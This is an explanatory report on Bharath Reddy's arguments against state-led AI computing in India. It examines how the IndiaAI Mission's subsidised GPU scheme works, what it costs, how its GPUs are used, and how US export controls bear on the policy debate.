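# Bharath Reddy on compute, GPUs and the IndiaAI Mission

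## What is the IndiaAI Mission, and how does it provide GPUs?

Bharath Reddy is an Associate Fellow in the High-Tech Geopolitics Programme of the Takshashila Institution, a policy institute in Bengaluru. He spent 12 years as a telecommunications engineer, writing software for 4G base stations. His Takshashila profile, *Bharath Reddy*, lists his subjects as AI governance, open-source technology and telecommunications. Since early 2024 he has argued, alone and with his co-author Rijesh Panicker, that the Indian state should not lead in building AI computing capacity and should spend its money on what private markets neglect. He mainly criticises the IndiaAI Mission, the Indian government's five-year AI programme, especially its scheme for cheap access to the chips that run AI models.

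### Compute and GPUs

Compute is the processing capacity that trains and runs AI systems. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its output. Most of that work is multiplying large grids of numbers. A graphics processing unit, or GPU, has thousands of cores that work side by side, each simpler than the smaller number of powerful cores in an ordinary processor. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, which takes much the same arithmetic, so the design also suits AI very well. The American company Nvidia dominates the market with chips such as the A100, H100, H200 and B200. AMD and Intel sell rivals, and Google makes the tensor processing unit, or TPU, solely for AI work.

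The number of GPUs a developer needs depends on the job. IndiaAI's *Ready Reckoner for Compute Users*, a government guide for applicants, suggests eight A100s for extracting text from scanned documents in bulk, training a speech-recognition model, or running a mid-sized language model for a few people at once. Training a large model from scratch takes far more. Sarvam, an Indian startup building a language model with the Mission's support, received 4,096 H100s, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*. Suppliers and buyers measure this capacity in GPU-hours (one GPU for one hour), and Sarvam's allocation would use about 98,000 of them a day if every GPU ran continuously.

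Few universities or young companies can buy hardware on that scale, and many struggle to rent it. The government's case for stepping in begins with this problem. In *Democratising AI in India* (2026), a background paper, the government's Press Information Bureau says limited access to computing power has confined AI development to a few large institutions.

### The Mission and its budget

The Cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of ₹10,371.92 crore over five years. A crore is ten million, so this is about ₹104 billion, or roughly $1.25 billion at the exchange rate then. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) runs the Mission through a division also called IndiaAI.

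The programme has seven pillars, one of which is compute. Another, the innovation centre, supports Indian foundation models, which are large models that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. A third is AIKosh, a platform that held 7,541 datasets by February 2026. The other four cover applications for public problems (such as crop disease and disaster warning), fellowships and training, finance for startups, and "safe and trusted" AI, which includes research on bias and deepfake detection.

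Compute gets by far the largest share of the mission's budget. Organiser's *Government accelerates IndiaAI GPU access portal as DeepSeek challenges AI compute norms* (2025) put its allocation at ₹4,563.36 crore, or 44% of the total. Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, cites Reddy's analysis of the pillar-by-pillar split that the government gave the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, in December 2024. Reddy found that compute subsidies took over 40% of the money, with little sign of funding attention for the other pillars.

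The ₹10,372 crore is a five-year ceiling, and the yearly sums have been well below the average it implies. Sahdev reports that the Mission spent about ₹800 crore of a ₹2,000 crore budget in one year and received about ₹1,000 crore for the next.

### How the scheme works

The state does not own the GPUs in this scheme. Private firms buy them, house them in their own or rented data centres and lease them out by the hour. What the government does is choose the firms, fix the prices and pay part of the bill for users it approves. (The older National Supercomputing Mission works differently, with machines at public universities and research institutes.)

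MeitY began the process on 16 August 2024 by calling for firms to supply 10,000 GPUs. According to IndiaAI, more than 50 firms attended a pre-bid meeting, and 19 had submitted proposals by the extended deadline of 28 November. Ten passed the technical evaluation, including Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and the data-centre company Yotta. Officials opened these firms' price bids on 22 January 2025.

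Each firm quoted an hourly price for every type of GPU it wanted to supply, with separate prices for hourly use and for reservations of one, six and twelve months. According to MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025), the lowest bidder for each type won a place on the government's list of approved suppliers (empanelment). Other bidders could join the list for that type only by matching the lowest bid, known as the L1 price. An approved user therefore pays the same rate for a given GPU whichever firm supplies it.

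The January announcement listed more than 18,000 GPUs, but a ministerial reply in the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house, listed only 14,517 on offer at L1 prices two months later. Several bidders had most likely not yet matched those prices. Later rounds of bidding again put pressure on suppliers to lower their prices. After the third, officials asked existing suppliers to match the revised L1 prices, according to ICAI's *IndiaAI Mission Accelerates AI Infrastructure with 3,850 GPU and TPU Boost*.

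The Mission also subsidises the already low price. It pays up to 40% of the cost of compute for ordinary approved users. For the startups it has selected to build foundation models, it pays 100%, according to a person close to the scheme cited in a Moneycontrol report that Outlook Business carried. The one worked example seems inconsistent with that, since Sarvam received a subsidy of ₹98.68 crore on a project costing ₹246.71 crore, which is almost exactly 40%. The Mission also offers model builders grants, compute credits and equity investment, which may have covered the remaining 60%, but this can't be confirmed from the published figures.

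Users apply through a website, the IndiaAI Compute Portal, which MeitY opened on 6 March 2025. The Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* summarises who may do so:

- startups with official recognition and experience in AI
- researchers with an h-index of at least 5 (five papers with five or more citations each) or an equivalent citation record
- small and medium-sized businesses
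- government bodies

The portal's eligibility page adds a financial test for startups, based on ₹50 lakh (₹5 million) in annual revenue or ₹100 lakh (₹10 million) in funding. It also adds a route for students who hold an IndiaAI fellowship.

An applicant registers, then submits a project proposal with the technical approach, the expected impact and an estimate of the GPUs and services required. According to IndiaAI's portal guidance, requests for fewer than 5,000 GPU-hours are approved automatically, and larger ones go to the Program Monitoring and Evaluation Committee. Eight GPUs running day and night would take 26 days to use 5,000 GPU-hours, which is enough for a good deal of academic work. Sarvam's 4,096 GPUs would use them in about 75 minutes, so anyone training a large model has to go through the committee.

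The committee accepts requests from the 1st to the 25th of each month and publishes the list of approved users on the 10th of the following month. A startup that applies on 26 March therefore hears on 10 May. Approved users pay the supplier whatever the subsidy does not cover. The portal also publishes a register of allocations, with each applicant's name, the number and type of GPUs, the supplier and the subsidy. The subsidies listed in IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users* add up to about ₹1,326 crore, or 29% of the compute budget. This is the amount allocated, not necessarily the amount paid out.

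### What an hour costs

MeitY published the January 2025 L1 prices alongside market prices. For example, the market price of an AMD MI300X was ₹378 an hour with no longer commitment. Jio Platforms made the lowest bid, ₹210.28, which is 44% less. If the Mission pays its full 40% of that bid, the user pays the other 60%, about ₹126, which is a third of the market price.

This assumes that the 40% comes off the L1 price, not the market price, and the official documents support this. MeitY's January release describes the subsidy as a further reduction after the bids. The Rajya Sabha reply gives an average L1 price of ₹115 and says the government will "additionally" support 40% of the cost. Sixty per cent of ₹115 is ₹69, close to the ₹65 that ministers quote as the average price to users. The price list in the *Ready Reckoner* is also consistent, because its March 2026 rate for eight A100s is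 the L1 price from an earlier round with no subsidy deducted.

Here is the same calculation for some other GPUs, using January 2025 on-demand prices for a single unit and the full 40% subsidy.

| GPU | Market price (₹/hour) | L1 price | Paid by the Mission | Paid by the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI300X | 378.00 | 210.28 | 84.11 | 126.17 |
| Nvidia H100 SXM | 480.00 | 170.00 | 68.00 | 102.00 |
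| Nvidia H200 SXM | 645.00 | 140.00 | 56.00 | 84.00 |
| Intel Gaudi 2 | 110.00 | 64.00 | 25.60 | 38.40 |
| Nvidia L4 | 221.08 | 50.00 | 20.00 | 30.00 |

Most of the saving comes from suppliers' discounts rather than from the taxpayer. On the MI300X, the user saves about ₹252 an hour against the market price. The supplier accepted a discount of ₹168 an hour to get on the list, and the Mission pays the other ₹84.

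The discount percentages are less reliable than the bids, though, because they are calculated from published market prices. Large customers can often negotiate those prices down, and a few look wrong. The table lists a market price of ₹480 for one H100 SXM but ₹11,208 for a set of eight, nearly three times what eight single ones would cost. This is why the L1 price for the set shows a discount of 88%.

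The Press Information Bureau writes that more than 38,000 GPUs "are available at ₹65 per hour", but siliconindia's *IndiaAI Mission Powers Ahead with Subsidised GPUs, Indigenous Models & Skill Push* reports that the minister told the Lok Sabha this was an average. Prices for individual GPUs vary widely. In the second round of bidding, in May 2025, the L1 price was ₹45 for an L4, a small chip for light work, and ₹323 for a B200, a much newer and more powerful one. With the full subsidy, these fall to ₹27 and ₹194. The MI300X also got cheaper in that round, when Cyfuture bid ₹168.22, a fifth below Jio's price, which brought the cost to a subsidised user down to about ₹101.

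### How many GPUs are on offer

The scheme passed its target of 10,000 GPUs in its first round. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) gives that round's total as 18,693, including 12,896 H100s. By May 2025 the ministry had reduced that figure to 18,417 and added 15,916 from the second round, for a total of 34,333, according to MeitY's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025). A third round later that year added 3,850, taking the count past 38,000. The latest exact official figure is 38,231, from March 2026, in *IndiaAI Mission Onboards 38,231 GPUs, Approves 190 Projects to Boost Ecosystem* (2026).

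These totals count every chip equally, even though an L4 is much less powerful than a B200. They also include some chips that are not GPUs. Of the 3,850 chips in the third round, 1,050 were Google TPUs, which the Press Information Bureau elsewhere describes as additional to the 38,000. And a GPU on offer may not be installed yet. In June 2025, when the official count was 34,333, suppliers had installed about 17,300, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission*. The installed figure doesn't measure how many GPUs are in use.

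In February 2026, at an international AI summit in New Delhi, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced 20,000 more GPUs "in the coming weeks". The Press Information Bureau's *India's AI Moment* (2026) said this would take the total above 58,000. The expansion has been slower than announced. Nine firms cleared the technical stage of a fourth round, and Yotta alone proposed 17,000 Nvidia B300s, but bidders complained that costs were rising and that contracts were too short to justify the investment (*Nine firms clear technical stage in IndiaAI GPU tender*). In October 2026 officials still described the latest round, now for 10,000 GPUs, as upcoming. An undated trade report, *MeitY adds 24000 GPUs to strengthen AI innovation*, puts the total at 62,000 already, which matches no official count.

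The terms have changed along with the timetable. In the earlier rounds, suppliers on the list had no guaranteed sales. In the latest round, the government will buy five years of GPU time from the winning firms and allocate it to users as they apply, an official told Business Standard. The ministry has also agreed to let suppliers sell capacity to customers abroad at commercial rates, because Indian demand has not used enough of it. Separately, the government has ordered a large AI computer for a state data centre in Delhi, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). It is buying this machine rather than subsidising the use of someone else's.

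Buying five years of GPU time in advance moves the risk of idle GPUs from the suppliers to the state. At the average L1 price of ₹115 per GPU-hour, running 10,000 GPUs round the clock for five years would cost about ₹5,000 crore, more than the Mission's entire compute budget. Long contracts usually have lower rates, and users would pay back part of the cost, but only for the hours they book.

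## Why does Reddy oppose state-led AI computing infrastructure?

Reddy opposed state-led AI computing infrastructure before the Cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission. In early 2024, the government announced a ₹10,000 crore plan for "sovereign AI" computing. Sovereign AI is a loose term for national control over some or all of the chips, data centres, data and models behind AI. The plan would offer processing power as a service to Indian startups, particularly in agriculture, healthcare and education. In *GoI's Rs 10,000 crore plan for a 'sovereign AI' computing infrastructure*, an article for the news site Moneycontrol, Reddy argued that this was "not the best use of public funds". He assumed that the state would buy the GPUs and run the facilities itself, and most of his objections are to that arrangement.

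### Is there a market failure?

The usual economic justification for public spending is a market failure, in which private markets supply too little of something valuable to society. Reddy finds no such failure in computing. Developers who need GPUs can rent them from a cloud provider, add more as their work grows and stop paying when it ends, which for most users is cheaper and simpler than owning the hardware. Three American companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) hold about 65% of the world cloud market, but Reddy attributes this to economies of scale and thinks the market works well enough without the state.

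He also doubts that the state would do the job well, partly because of timing. Buyers of Nvidia's H100 were waiting up to 52 weeks, so a government that ordered at once could have waited a year for its GPUs, by which time newer chips and more cloud suppliers might have been available. The 52-week figure comes from *It is necessary to reevaluate the Indian government's Rs 10,000 crore proposal*, a reworded blog repost of the Moneycontrol article, and does not appear in Takshashila's abstract of that article. It is plausible, though. In *A Pathway to AI Governance*, a Takshashila discussion document first issued in 2023, Reddy, Pai and colleagues (2024) expected the H100 to stay scarce until mid-2024. They also pointed out that a startup with reliable access only to older GPUs may reach the market later than its competitors.

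A state computing facility would also be difficult to maintain, because computing facilities need specialist staff and continuing investment in hardware and software. It would connect poorly with the other services that commercial clouds sell.

If the state provides the GPUs, officials have to decide who gets them. In a market, users who value an hour of computing more will pay more for it, and a rising price encourages suppliers to buy more hardware. Officials who allocate time to priority projects don't have this price signal, and may give too much to some users and too little to others.

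Reddy's last objection is the cost of public money. A rupee of public spending usually costs society more than a rupee, because taxes discourage some useful work and investment. According to the repost, Reddy put the cost at ₹3 for every rupee spent. No other source confirms that figure, so it's best treated as an illustration. If it is right, the Mission's ₹4,563 crore for compute would need to produce about ₹13,690 crore of benefits to be worthwhile. At ₹1.50 per rupee, it would still need to produce about ₹6,845 crore.

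The reposted article makes an exception for defence and national security, where some work needs computing under national control. Reddy doesn't extend the exception to Indian data in general, because he thinks data can be just as safe and useful when a company stores it abroad. Where the law requires local storage, he expects private firms to provide it more efficiently than the state.

### Compute as a strategic resource

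Reddy does take the geopolitics of computing seriously. *Building the Yard* (Reddy, 2024), an essay for the University of Pennsylvania's Center for the Advanced Study of India, describes AI as a supply chain with four layers. Data and computation go into models, which support applications. Companies need access to all four layers to compete, and some giants, such as Google, operate in every one.

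Reddy is concerned about the three cloud companies because they also build models and applications, not because of their 65% share in itself. A startup may therefore be renting its computers from a direct competitor. The discussion document gives the example of egress fees, which cloud companies charge customers for moving data out. Moving data in is usually free, so leaving becomes more expensive as a customer's data accumulates. Reddy proposes that competition regulators watch for such fees, restrictive contracts and unfair pricing.

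The chip market is even more concentrated. Nvidia has over 90% of the market for AI GPUs, partly because developers have built much of their work on its software platform, CUDA. Nvidia is also subject to American law, and the US aims to keep control of the chokepoints in critical technologies. Reddy expects competition to produce alternatives eventually, but he accepts that until then, dependence on Nvidia is a geopolitical risk that India needs to reduce.

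Competition policy seems a weak answer to that risk. An Indian regulator can penalise a cloud company for unfair contracts in India, but it can't create a rival to Nvidia or change American export law. The Indian government can't do either by buying GPUs. Reddy and colleagues argue in the discussion document that a sovereign computing strategy based on buying chips would still depend on Nvidia. Rival chips can run CUDA programs through translation software, but Nvidia's licence terms prohibit this.

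A domestic data centre does limit how quickly a foreign government could cut India off. A cloud company can close an account at once. Export controls can stop new GPUs from arriving, but those already installed in India will generally keep working. Owning the hardware therefore gives India perhaps a few years before the chips become outdated.

The discussion document, which Reddy wrote with four others, is more favourable to state computing than his own article. The five authors see a strong case for domestic capacity as protection against disasters and supply disruptions. They recommend sovereign computing for military and government use that would also serve industry and academia, which is wider than the exception in Reddy's article. But they want this capacity to be modest, because small models for particular Indian problems need less computing, and because India had no reliable measure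 of its existing capacity or future demand. The document therefore supports a limited version of the policy Reddy criticises, though the difference from his article may reflect compromise among the five.

### Export controls and India

The risk became concrete in January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration introduced its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a set of export rules that sorted countries into three tiers. The US and 18 allies had unrestricted access to advanced AI chips, and arms-embargoed countries such as China had none. India was in the middle tier, with an effective cap of about 50,000 GPUs, according to a KPMG partner quoted in Business Today's *Geopolitics of GPUs* (2026). Large cloud providers could place no more than 7% of their global AI capacity in any one middle-tier country. The Trump administration repealed the framework in May 2025, just before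 it was due to take effect.

Reddy, Panicker and colleagues (2025), in *What the Repeal of the US AI Diffusion Framework Means for India*, welcomed the repeal but thought the caps had been so far above Indian demand that India could have had all the chips it wanted for the next few years. Sahu and Rao (2025), in *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000...*, had already described four legal routes for buying them. Reddy and his co-authors thought uncertainty would have done more harm than the caps, because multinational companies might have moved talent and investment from their Indian technology centres to countries with unrestricted access. They concluded that, since Indian firms could now buy freely, the government's emphasis on procuring GPUs "warrants reconsideration".

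Reddy and his co-authors' estimate of demand looks too low in hindsight. An American semiconductor executive told the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, that India would soon exceed the cap, which for next-generation chips was only about 17,000. By February 2026, according to Yotta's chief executive, India was importing 20,000 to 25,000 high-end GPUs a year, enough to reach 50,000 in two to two and a half years. Six months later, Business Standard's *Yotta to order 50K Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs* (2026) reported that Yotta alone was preparing to order 50,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs and 45,000 GB300s, in total nearly twice the old cap. The GPUs might not all be delivered, and the legal routes might have allowed more than 50,000, but the cap could have mattered much sooner than they expected.

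The same orders support his view that private firms will build computing capacity without the state. In August 2026 the engineering company Larsen & Toubro won a contract to build a Chennai facility with 10,000 Nvidia B300s for Together AI, an American cloud company. The contract is worth between ₹10,000 crore and ₹15,000 crore, according to The Pioneer's *L&T wins mega order for India's largest AI cluster* (2026). The Mission's total five-year budget is at the bottom of that range.

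India currently has good access to chips. Business Today reported in February 2026 that India faced no American restrictions on advanced AI chips. An interim trade agreement also promised more trade in GPUs, although an analyst quoted in the report called it a signal of stability rather than a binding commitment. In November the US began requiring licences for advanced AI chips going to Singapore, Indonesia, Brazil, Malaysia and Thailand, but not India, according to Webindia123's *US tightens export controls on advanced AI chips* (2026).

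Hindustan Times' *Trump administration tightens AI chip export rules* (2026) explained that the new rule was meant to stop China from using Nvidia chips through data centres abroad. Reddy and his co-authors had noted in 2025 that Malaysia's imports of AI chips were soaring and that its data centres' main clients were reportedly Chinese. India could attract the same suspicion if its data centres rented GPUs to the wrong customers. That risk is greater now that MeitY has agreed to let Mission suppliers sell capacity abroad.

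Reddy and his co-authors do not expect export controls to disappear. They see a reason for India to develop a baseline ability to make advanced AI chips, but think the country is highly unlikely to do so quickly on its own because it relies heavily on foreign software and machinery.

### The case for sovereign compute

Supporters of state involvement think a working market is not enough. "We are determined that we must have our own sovereign AI," said Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior IT minister, in remarks quoted in the AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalisms Chapter 4* (2024). He rejected the view that India should be happy with any AI ecosystem on its soil, whether Google, Meta or Indian companies drove it.

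Ajay Kumar, a former defence secretary, made a more detailed case in a Business Standard column, *BharatCompute for AI ascendancy* (2024). Kumar put the market price of AI computing at $1 to $4 per GPU-hour, or roughly ₹83 to ₹330 at the time, excluding memory and other infrastructure. He wanted the government to set up facilities for people who could not afford this. He suggested judging the programme by the growth of AI startups, and also wanted it to meet India's strategic and security needs.

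A high price is not in itself a market failure. The argument is stronger if the work has benefits that the buyer of GPU time can't charge for. A university team that builds a speech dataset or an open model for a smaller Indian language may help thousands of people who never pay for it. The team will then buy less GPU time than would be best for society, even if the cloud market is perfectly competitive. Reddy's article is mostly about whether private firms will supply GPUs, and the evidence of 2026 suggests that they will. Kumar is asking who can afford them, since even ten thousand GPUs in Chennai are of little use to a local university that can't pay for them.

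This is a good argument for subsidizing some users' computing bills, but not for having the state own the hardware, since a researcher could spend the subsidy with any cloud provider.

The stronger argument for domestic facilities is security. Reddy and his colleagues acknowledge in the discussion document that foreign cloud companies may have to hand over data to their own governments. Indian officials also worry about losing access to advanced models. "We can't have abrupt cut-offs," S. Krishnan, the IT ministry's top civil servant, said during talks with the US, according to ANI's *US-India AI Talks* (2026). If an American company withdrew a model, GPUs alone would not replace it, but India would need them to run a substitute.

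India also started with little computing capacity. A Carnegie Endowment (2024) essay on the country's compute debate described a recurring view that India needed more capacity to meet its AI ambitions, and put the National Supercomputing Mission at 24.83 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second). By September 2026, the mission had 40 machines with a combined 68 petaflops, according to Prokerala's *India's supercomputing capabilities expanding to support AI, weather forecasting, scientific research* (2026). The state can evidently run research computers, but running a cloud service for thousands of startups is a different task.

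Countries with little advanced computing of their own can still have partial control, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Scarcity, Sovereignty, Strategy*. Canada decides which computing must be under national control and buys the rest commercially, according to Tech Policy Press' *Rethinking Sovereign AI as Strategy*. The European Union is committing around €200 billion to AI infrastructure and still depends on American cloud companies. Canada's approach is fairly close to Reddy's exception for defence, but it covers a broader range of sensitive work. Much of the disagreement is about which computing a government should control. For example, a government might reasonably want health records and tax data on computers it controls, even though they are not military secrets.

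Another Takshashila Institution paper, *The Case for Open Compute Architecture* (2026), reaches a different conclusion about what the state should build. It accepts that subsidised Nvidia GPUs help in the short run but calls them self-defeating in the long run, because they deepen India's dependence on private American companies and US export law. Its answer includes public computing clusters that can use chips from different makers, which would avoid tying India to one company's technology.

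### How the objections apply to the Mission

The government did not adopt the plan that Reddy criticised. Private firms buy and run most of the Mission's GPUs, so much of his concern about skill and upkeep no longer applies. These firms also carry most of the risk of buying too late or owning outdated chips. For instance, when the lowest bid for an MI300X fell in the second round, suppliers had to accept less.

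The scheme also secured far more GPUs than its target, which the Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls "genuine progress". But the portal opened a year after Cabinet approval. Reddy's warning about delay was reasonable, although tendering took up much of that year.

The latest bidding round shifts some of the risk of ageing hardware back to the state, because the government buys five years of GPU time in advance. An official told Business Standard that the aim is to give suppliers a return that will attract investors. But Sahdev estimates that a GPU is outdated within a few years and close to scrap after about eight. Unless the contracts allow for lower prices or newer chips, the government will be paying the original rate for old hardware by the fifth year. It could still save money if prices rise, and bidders have complained about rising costs, but it would be risking public money on the chip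 market.

Officials also still allocate computing power. Automatic approval of small requests limits the problem, but any scheme that sells well below the market price has to choose among users by some means other than price. For large requests, a government committee makes that choice.

The cost of public money also remains, though it is smaller than if the state had bought every GPU. Buying GPU time in advance narrows that difference.

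The AI computer that the government has ordered for Delhi is closer to what Reddy had in mind. ANI reported in *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* that it will have a capacity of around 1,100 petaflops and will be housed in a data centre of the National Informatics Centre, the government's own IT agency. In their post on the export rules, Reddy and his co-authors put Nvidia's Blackwell chips at 2.25 petaflops each. If both figures refer to the same kind of calculation, the new machine is equivalent to about 490 of those chips, a small addition to a scheme with more than 38,000 GPUs. Whether Reddy should object depends on who uses it. Defence work would fit the exception in his article, and the discussion document would also allow ordinary government work. If the machine mainly serves startups, all of his original objections will apply, including the cost of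 replacing it when it ages.

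## Has the subsidised GPU scheme borne out Reddy's warnings?

In April 2025, about seven weeks after the compute portal opened, Reddy and Rijesh Panicker turned from the government's original plan to the scheme it had adopted. MeitY had just announced continuous empanelment, which lets firms apply at any time to supply GPUs. Reddy and Panicker argued in *India's AI compute conundrum*, an article for The Hindu, that the process interferes with the market and creates bureaucratic hurdles for suppliers and users.

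Panicker and Reddy doubted that the prices could last. Suppliers have to match the lowest bid, and some bids were as much as 89% below the market price. One vendor attributed the low bids to "doing things that were never done before to reduce operational costs", a remark also found in a reprint, Southern Mail's *India's AI Compute Conundrum* (2025). They also asked whether this kind of bidding would achieve the scheme's goals of producing sovereign computing infrastructure and encouraging innovation in priority areas.

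Legacy IAS's *Indias AI compute conundrum*, an exam-coaching summary of the article, lists registering with government bodies and meeting revenue requirements among the hurdles for users. Such summaries are weak sources, but this point fits the portal's rules.

Panicker and Reddy accepted that the subsidy would raise demand in the near term and might help Indian providers grow. Continuous empanelment could also let in newer suppliers and prevent the existing ones from forming a cartel, if the ministry did it well. But they thought the industry could last only if companies were free to sell what customers wanted.

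### The 89% discount

Only one product in the first-round price table from the Press Information Bureau has a discount of 89%. It is a set of eight Nvidia H100 SXMs, which the Indian cloud company E2E Networks offered for ₹1,112 an hour on a six-month reservation. The table gives a market price of ₹10,265. (The discount on E2E's twelve-month price is slightly larger, at 89.9%.)

An implausible market price inflates both this discount and the on-demand discount for the same set. Eight single H100s would cost ₹3,204 at the table's market price, and E2E's discount from that price is 65%.

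A 65% discount is still large. Supply did fall at first, from more than 18,000 GPUs to about 14,000, because suppliers had to match the lowest bids, as Agrawal reported in *10 Firms Set To Provide 14K GPUs* (2025). But most of the lost supply returned within months.

The concessions in the article have held up fairly well. Four new companies joined in the second round, and the scheme had 15 suppliers by August 2026. Das (2025) reports in *Govt Spending on AI Makes India a Draw for Cloud Firms* that Jio, Tata Communications and Yotta were growing strongly on government-backed orders by mid-2025.

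There is less evidence on whether low bids mean poor service. In *E2E Networks*, a review for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Nishball and Patel rated the company "Underperforming" and called it their worst overall experience among the providers they tested. But they reviewed E2E's ordinary cloud service, and its problems may have nothing to do with the company's bids for the Mission.

### How many GPUs are in use?

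Published figures for the share of the scheme's GPUs in use range from about a fifth to two-thirds. The highest comes from a policy brief by the Centre for Society and Policy (2026) at the Indian Institute of Science, which took it from the portal in November 2025. The Takshashila Institution's post *Democratising Compute in India* gave a much lower figure in February 2026. A month later, the Economic Times published the most detailed figures, from a letter IndiaAI had sent to suppliers. The personal website veda.ng reproduces those figures.

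| Date | Source | What it counts | GPUs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Centre for Society and Policy | Allocated, out of more than 34,000 | 22,754 | about 66% |
| February 2026 | Takshashila Institution | "In use", out of about 40,000 | 15,114 | 38% |
| March 2026 | Economic Times, via veda.ng | Assigned, out of 33,099 committed | 12,638 | 38% |
| March 2026 | Economic Times, via veda.ng | Used by end users, out of 33,099 committed | 7,418 | 22% |

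Much of the disagreement is about what counts as use. Takshashila reports the same share of GPUs in use as the Economic Times reports assigned, so Takshashila's figure of 15,114 probably includes many GPUs that users had booked but weren't running. The November total may be higher because it adds up every allocation since the portal opened, including those that had ended. The 22% is the best available estimate of actual use, but it doesn't show how many hours a day each GPU was working.

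The counts of users also differ. Takshashila's figure of just over 300 matches the 305 beneficiaries the government reported to Parliament in February 2026. The government then reported 190 approved projects in March and 237 in August. A project can have several users, and the beneficiary categories may overlap, so the lower March figure doesn't mean users left.

In its August reply to Parliament, the government also said it had approved 93.18 lakh (9.3 million) GPU-hours. This total can't reliably be compared with the hours available because the government didn't specify the period or which projects it covers. The total also clearly leaves something out. Sarvam's six-month reservation of 4,096 H100s reportedly cost ₹246.71 crore. At E2E's six-month price of ₹139 an hour, that would buy about 177 lakh GPU-hours, nearly twice the official total for all 237 projects.

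The government could settle the question by publishing regular utilisation figures. Tarry Singh noted in *IndiaAI's Absorption Ceiling* (July 2026) that the Mission had promised utilisation reports "next quarter" but still had not released any.

In October a senior official told Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". The same month, *Hyperscaler Heaven?*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, described India's domestic computing capacity as "severely underutilized" despite the subsidised rates. Neither gave a new percentage, but they leave little doubt that underuse has continued since March.

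### Why are so many GPUs idle?

According to telecomlive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out*, the Economic Times attributed the underuse to slow deployment, slow allocation and users' lack of money. Rhodium adds weak demand. In the March figures, suppliers had committed 33,099 GPUs, of which 20,461 (62%) had no assigned user and another 5,220 (16%) had a user but were not in use. Slow approvals could explain the unassigned GPUs, but not the assigned ones that were idle, because their users had already been through the approval process.

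**Slow approvals** are the cause that most directly supports Reddy's warnings. The process is also more demanding than IndiaAI's promise of automatic approval for small requests suggests. According to the Centre for Society and Policy, whose work Amazon Web Services supports, the automatic route covers only unsubsidised requests of up to 5,000 GPU-hours and 50 GPUs. Even then, only senior researchers and IndiaAI fellows receive their GPUs directly. Students need an endorsement from their institution, and startups need clearance from a centre linked to MeitY. Anyone who wants the subsidy has to go to the monthly committee, which considers the project's clarity, national importance and social benefit, and the team's experience.

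These rules favour applicants who are good at paperwork. Omprakash Subbarao, who runs a research arm of the Indian Institute of Science, similarly said that first-come-first-served allocation could favour institutions that already know how to write proposals (Akshita Singh, *India's AI compute race*, 2026).

The evidence doesn't show how many people are waiting, since the official figures count approvals rather than applications. Approved projects rose by 47 between late March and early August 2026, roughly ten a month. That could mean the committee is slow or that very few people are applying. In its own post, Takshashila says only that bureaucracy "may" explain the low use.

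Some suppliers were slow to install their GPUs. In June 2025, only about half of the promised GPUs were installed, and Jio and CtrlS had not deployed any, according to Outlook Business. The two companies had until 7 August to do so. Another supplier, Cyfuture, had 80 of its 1,184 GPUs running and expected to install the rest within three to four months. E2E told Inc42 that all its GPUs had been available on the first day, while other suppliers had waited for purchase orders (*Over 17K GPUs Installed Under IndiaAI Mission*).

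If E2E is right, the delay was partly a business decision. A supplier with a low fixed price and no guaranteed customers has good reason not to buy expensive hardware until someone orders it. That gives some support to Panicker and Reddy's criticism of the bidding. But late installation should have mattered much less by March 2026, unless suppliers missed their deadlines by many months.

Even the subsidised price is high for a small company. E2E's price for eight H100s on a one-month reservation was ₹1,192 an hour, or about ₹8.6 lakh (₹860,000) for 30 days. With the full 40% subsidy, the user still pays about ₹5.1 lakh. That is about a tenth of annual revenue for a startup earning ₹50 lakh a year, the figure in the portal's eligibility test. This could explain why some approved users left their GPUs idle. That explanation doesn't support Reddy's diagnosis, because the obvious remedy is a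 bigger subsidy rather than a freer market.

Rhodium's explanation is weak demand, with India building computing capacity faster than its companies can use it. Investment commitments for data centres passed $300 billion in a year, and capacity should at least triple within three years, but Rhodium expects the new data centres to serve mainly foreign customers. Its analysis covers the whole country, so it can't show how much of the Mission's problem comes from demand.

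Weak demand would be evidence against the subsidy, but not specifically against bureaucracy. If Indian companies don't want GPUs at a third of the market price, removing the forms and the committee won't attract many of them. Weak demand would still support Panicker and Reddy's doubt that a subsidy can create a lasting market, and it would make adding more GPUs harder to justify.

The rules may also make demand look weaker than it is. More than 60% of startups asking for access want GPUs for inference, which means running a finished model for users, according to Abhijeet Kate of the consultancy digiCloud Solutions. A company with a chatbot needs GPUs every day for as long as it has customers. Kate said the scheme limited leases to seven days, which he considered a risk even for fine-tuning, the shorter job of adapting an existing model. Some of these companies may pay more for an ordinary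 cloud service instead, and the scheme's figures would not include their demand.

Reddy's doubts about subsidised demand have better support than his warning about bureaucracy. Slow approvals are probably part of the problem, but nobody has shown that they are most of it.

### What has the Mission spent?

Idle GPUs have cost taxpayers little so far because the Mission has paid out so little. PRS Legislative Research (2026) puts the Mission's spending for 2024–25 at ₹19 crore. The government budgeted ₹2,000 crore for the following year, then cut that to ₹800 crore, according to Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026). The ₹800 crore was a revised estimate, though Sahdev's column treats it as money spent. By 9 February 2026, with seven weeks of the financial year left, IndiaAI had received only ₹379 crore for that year.

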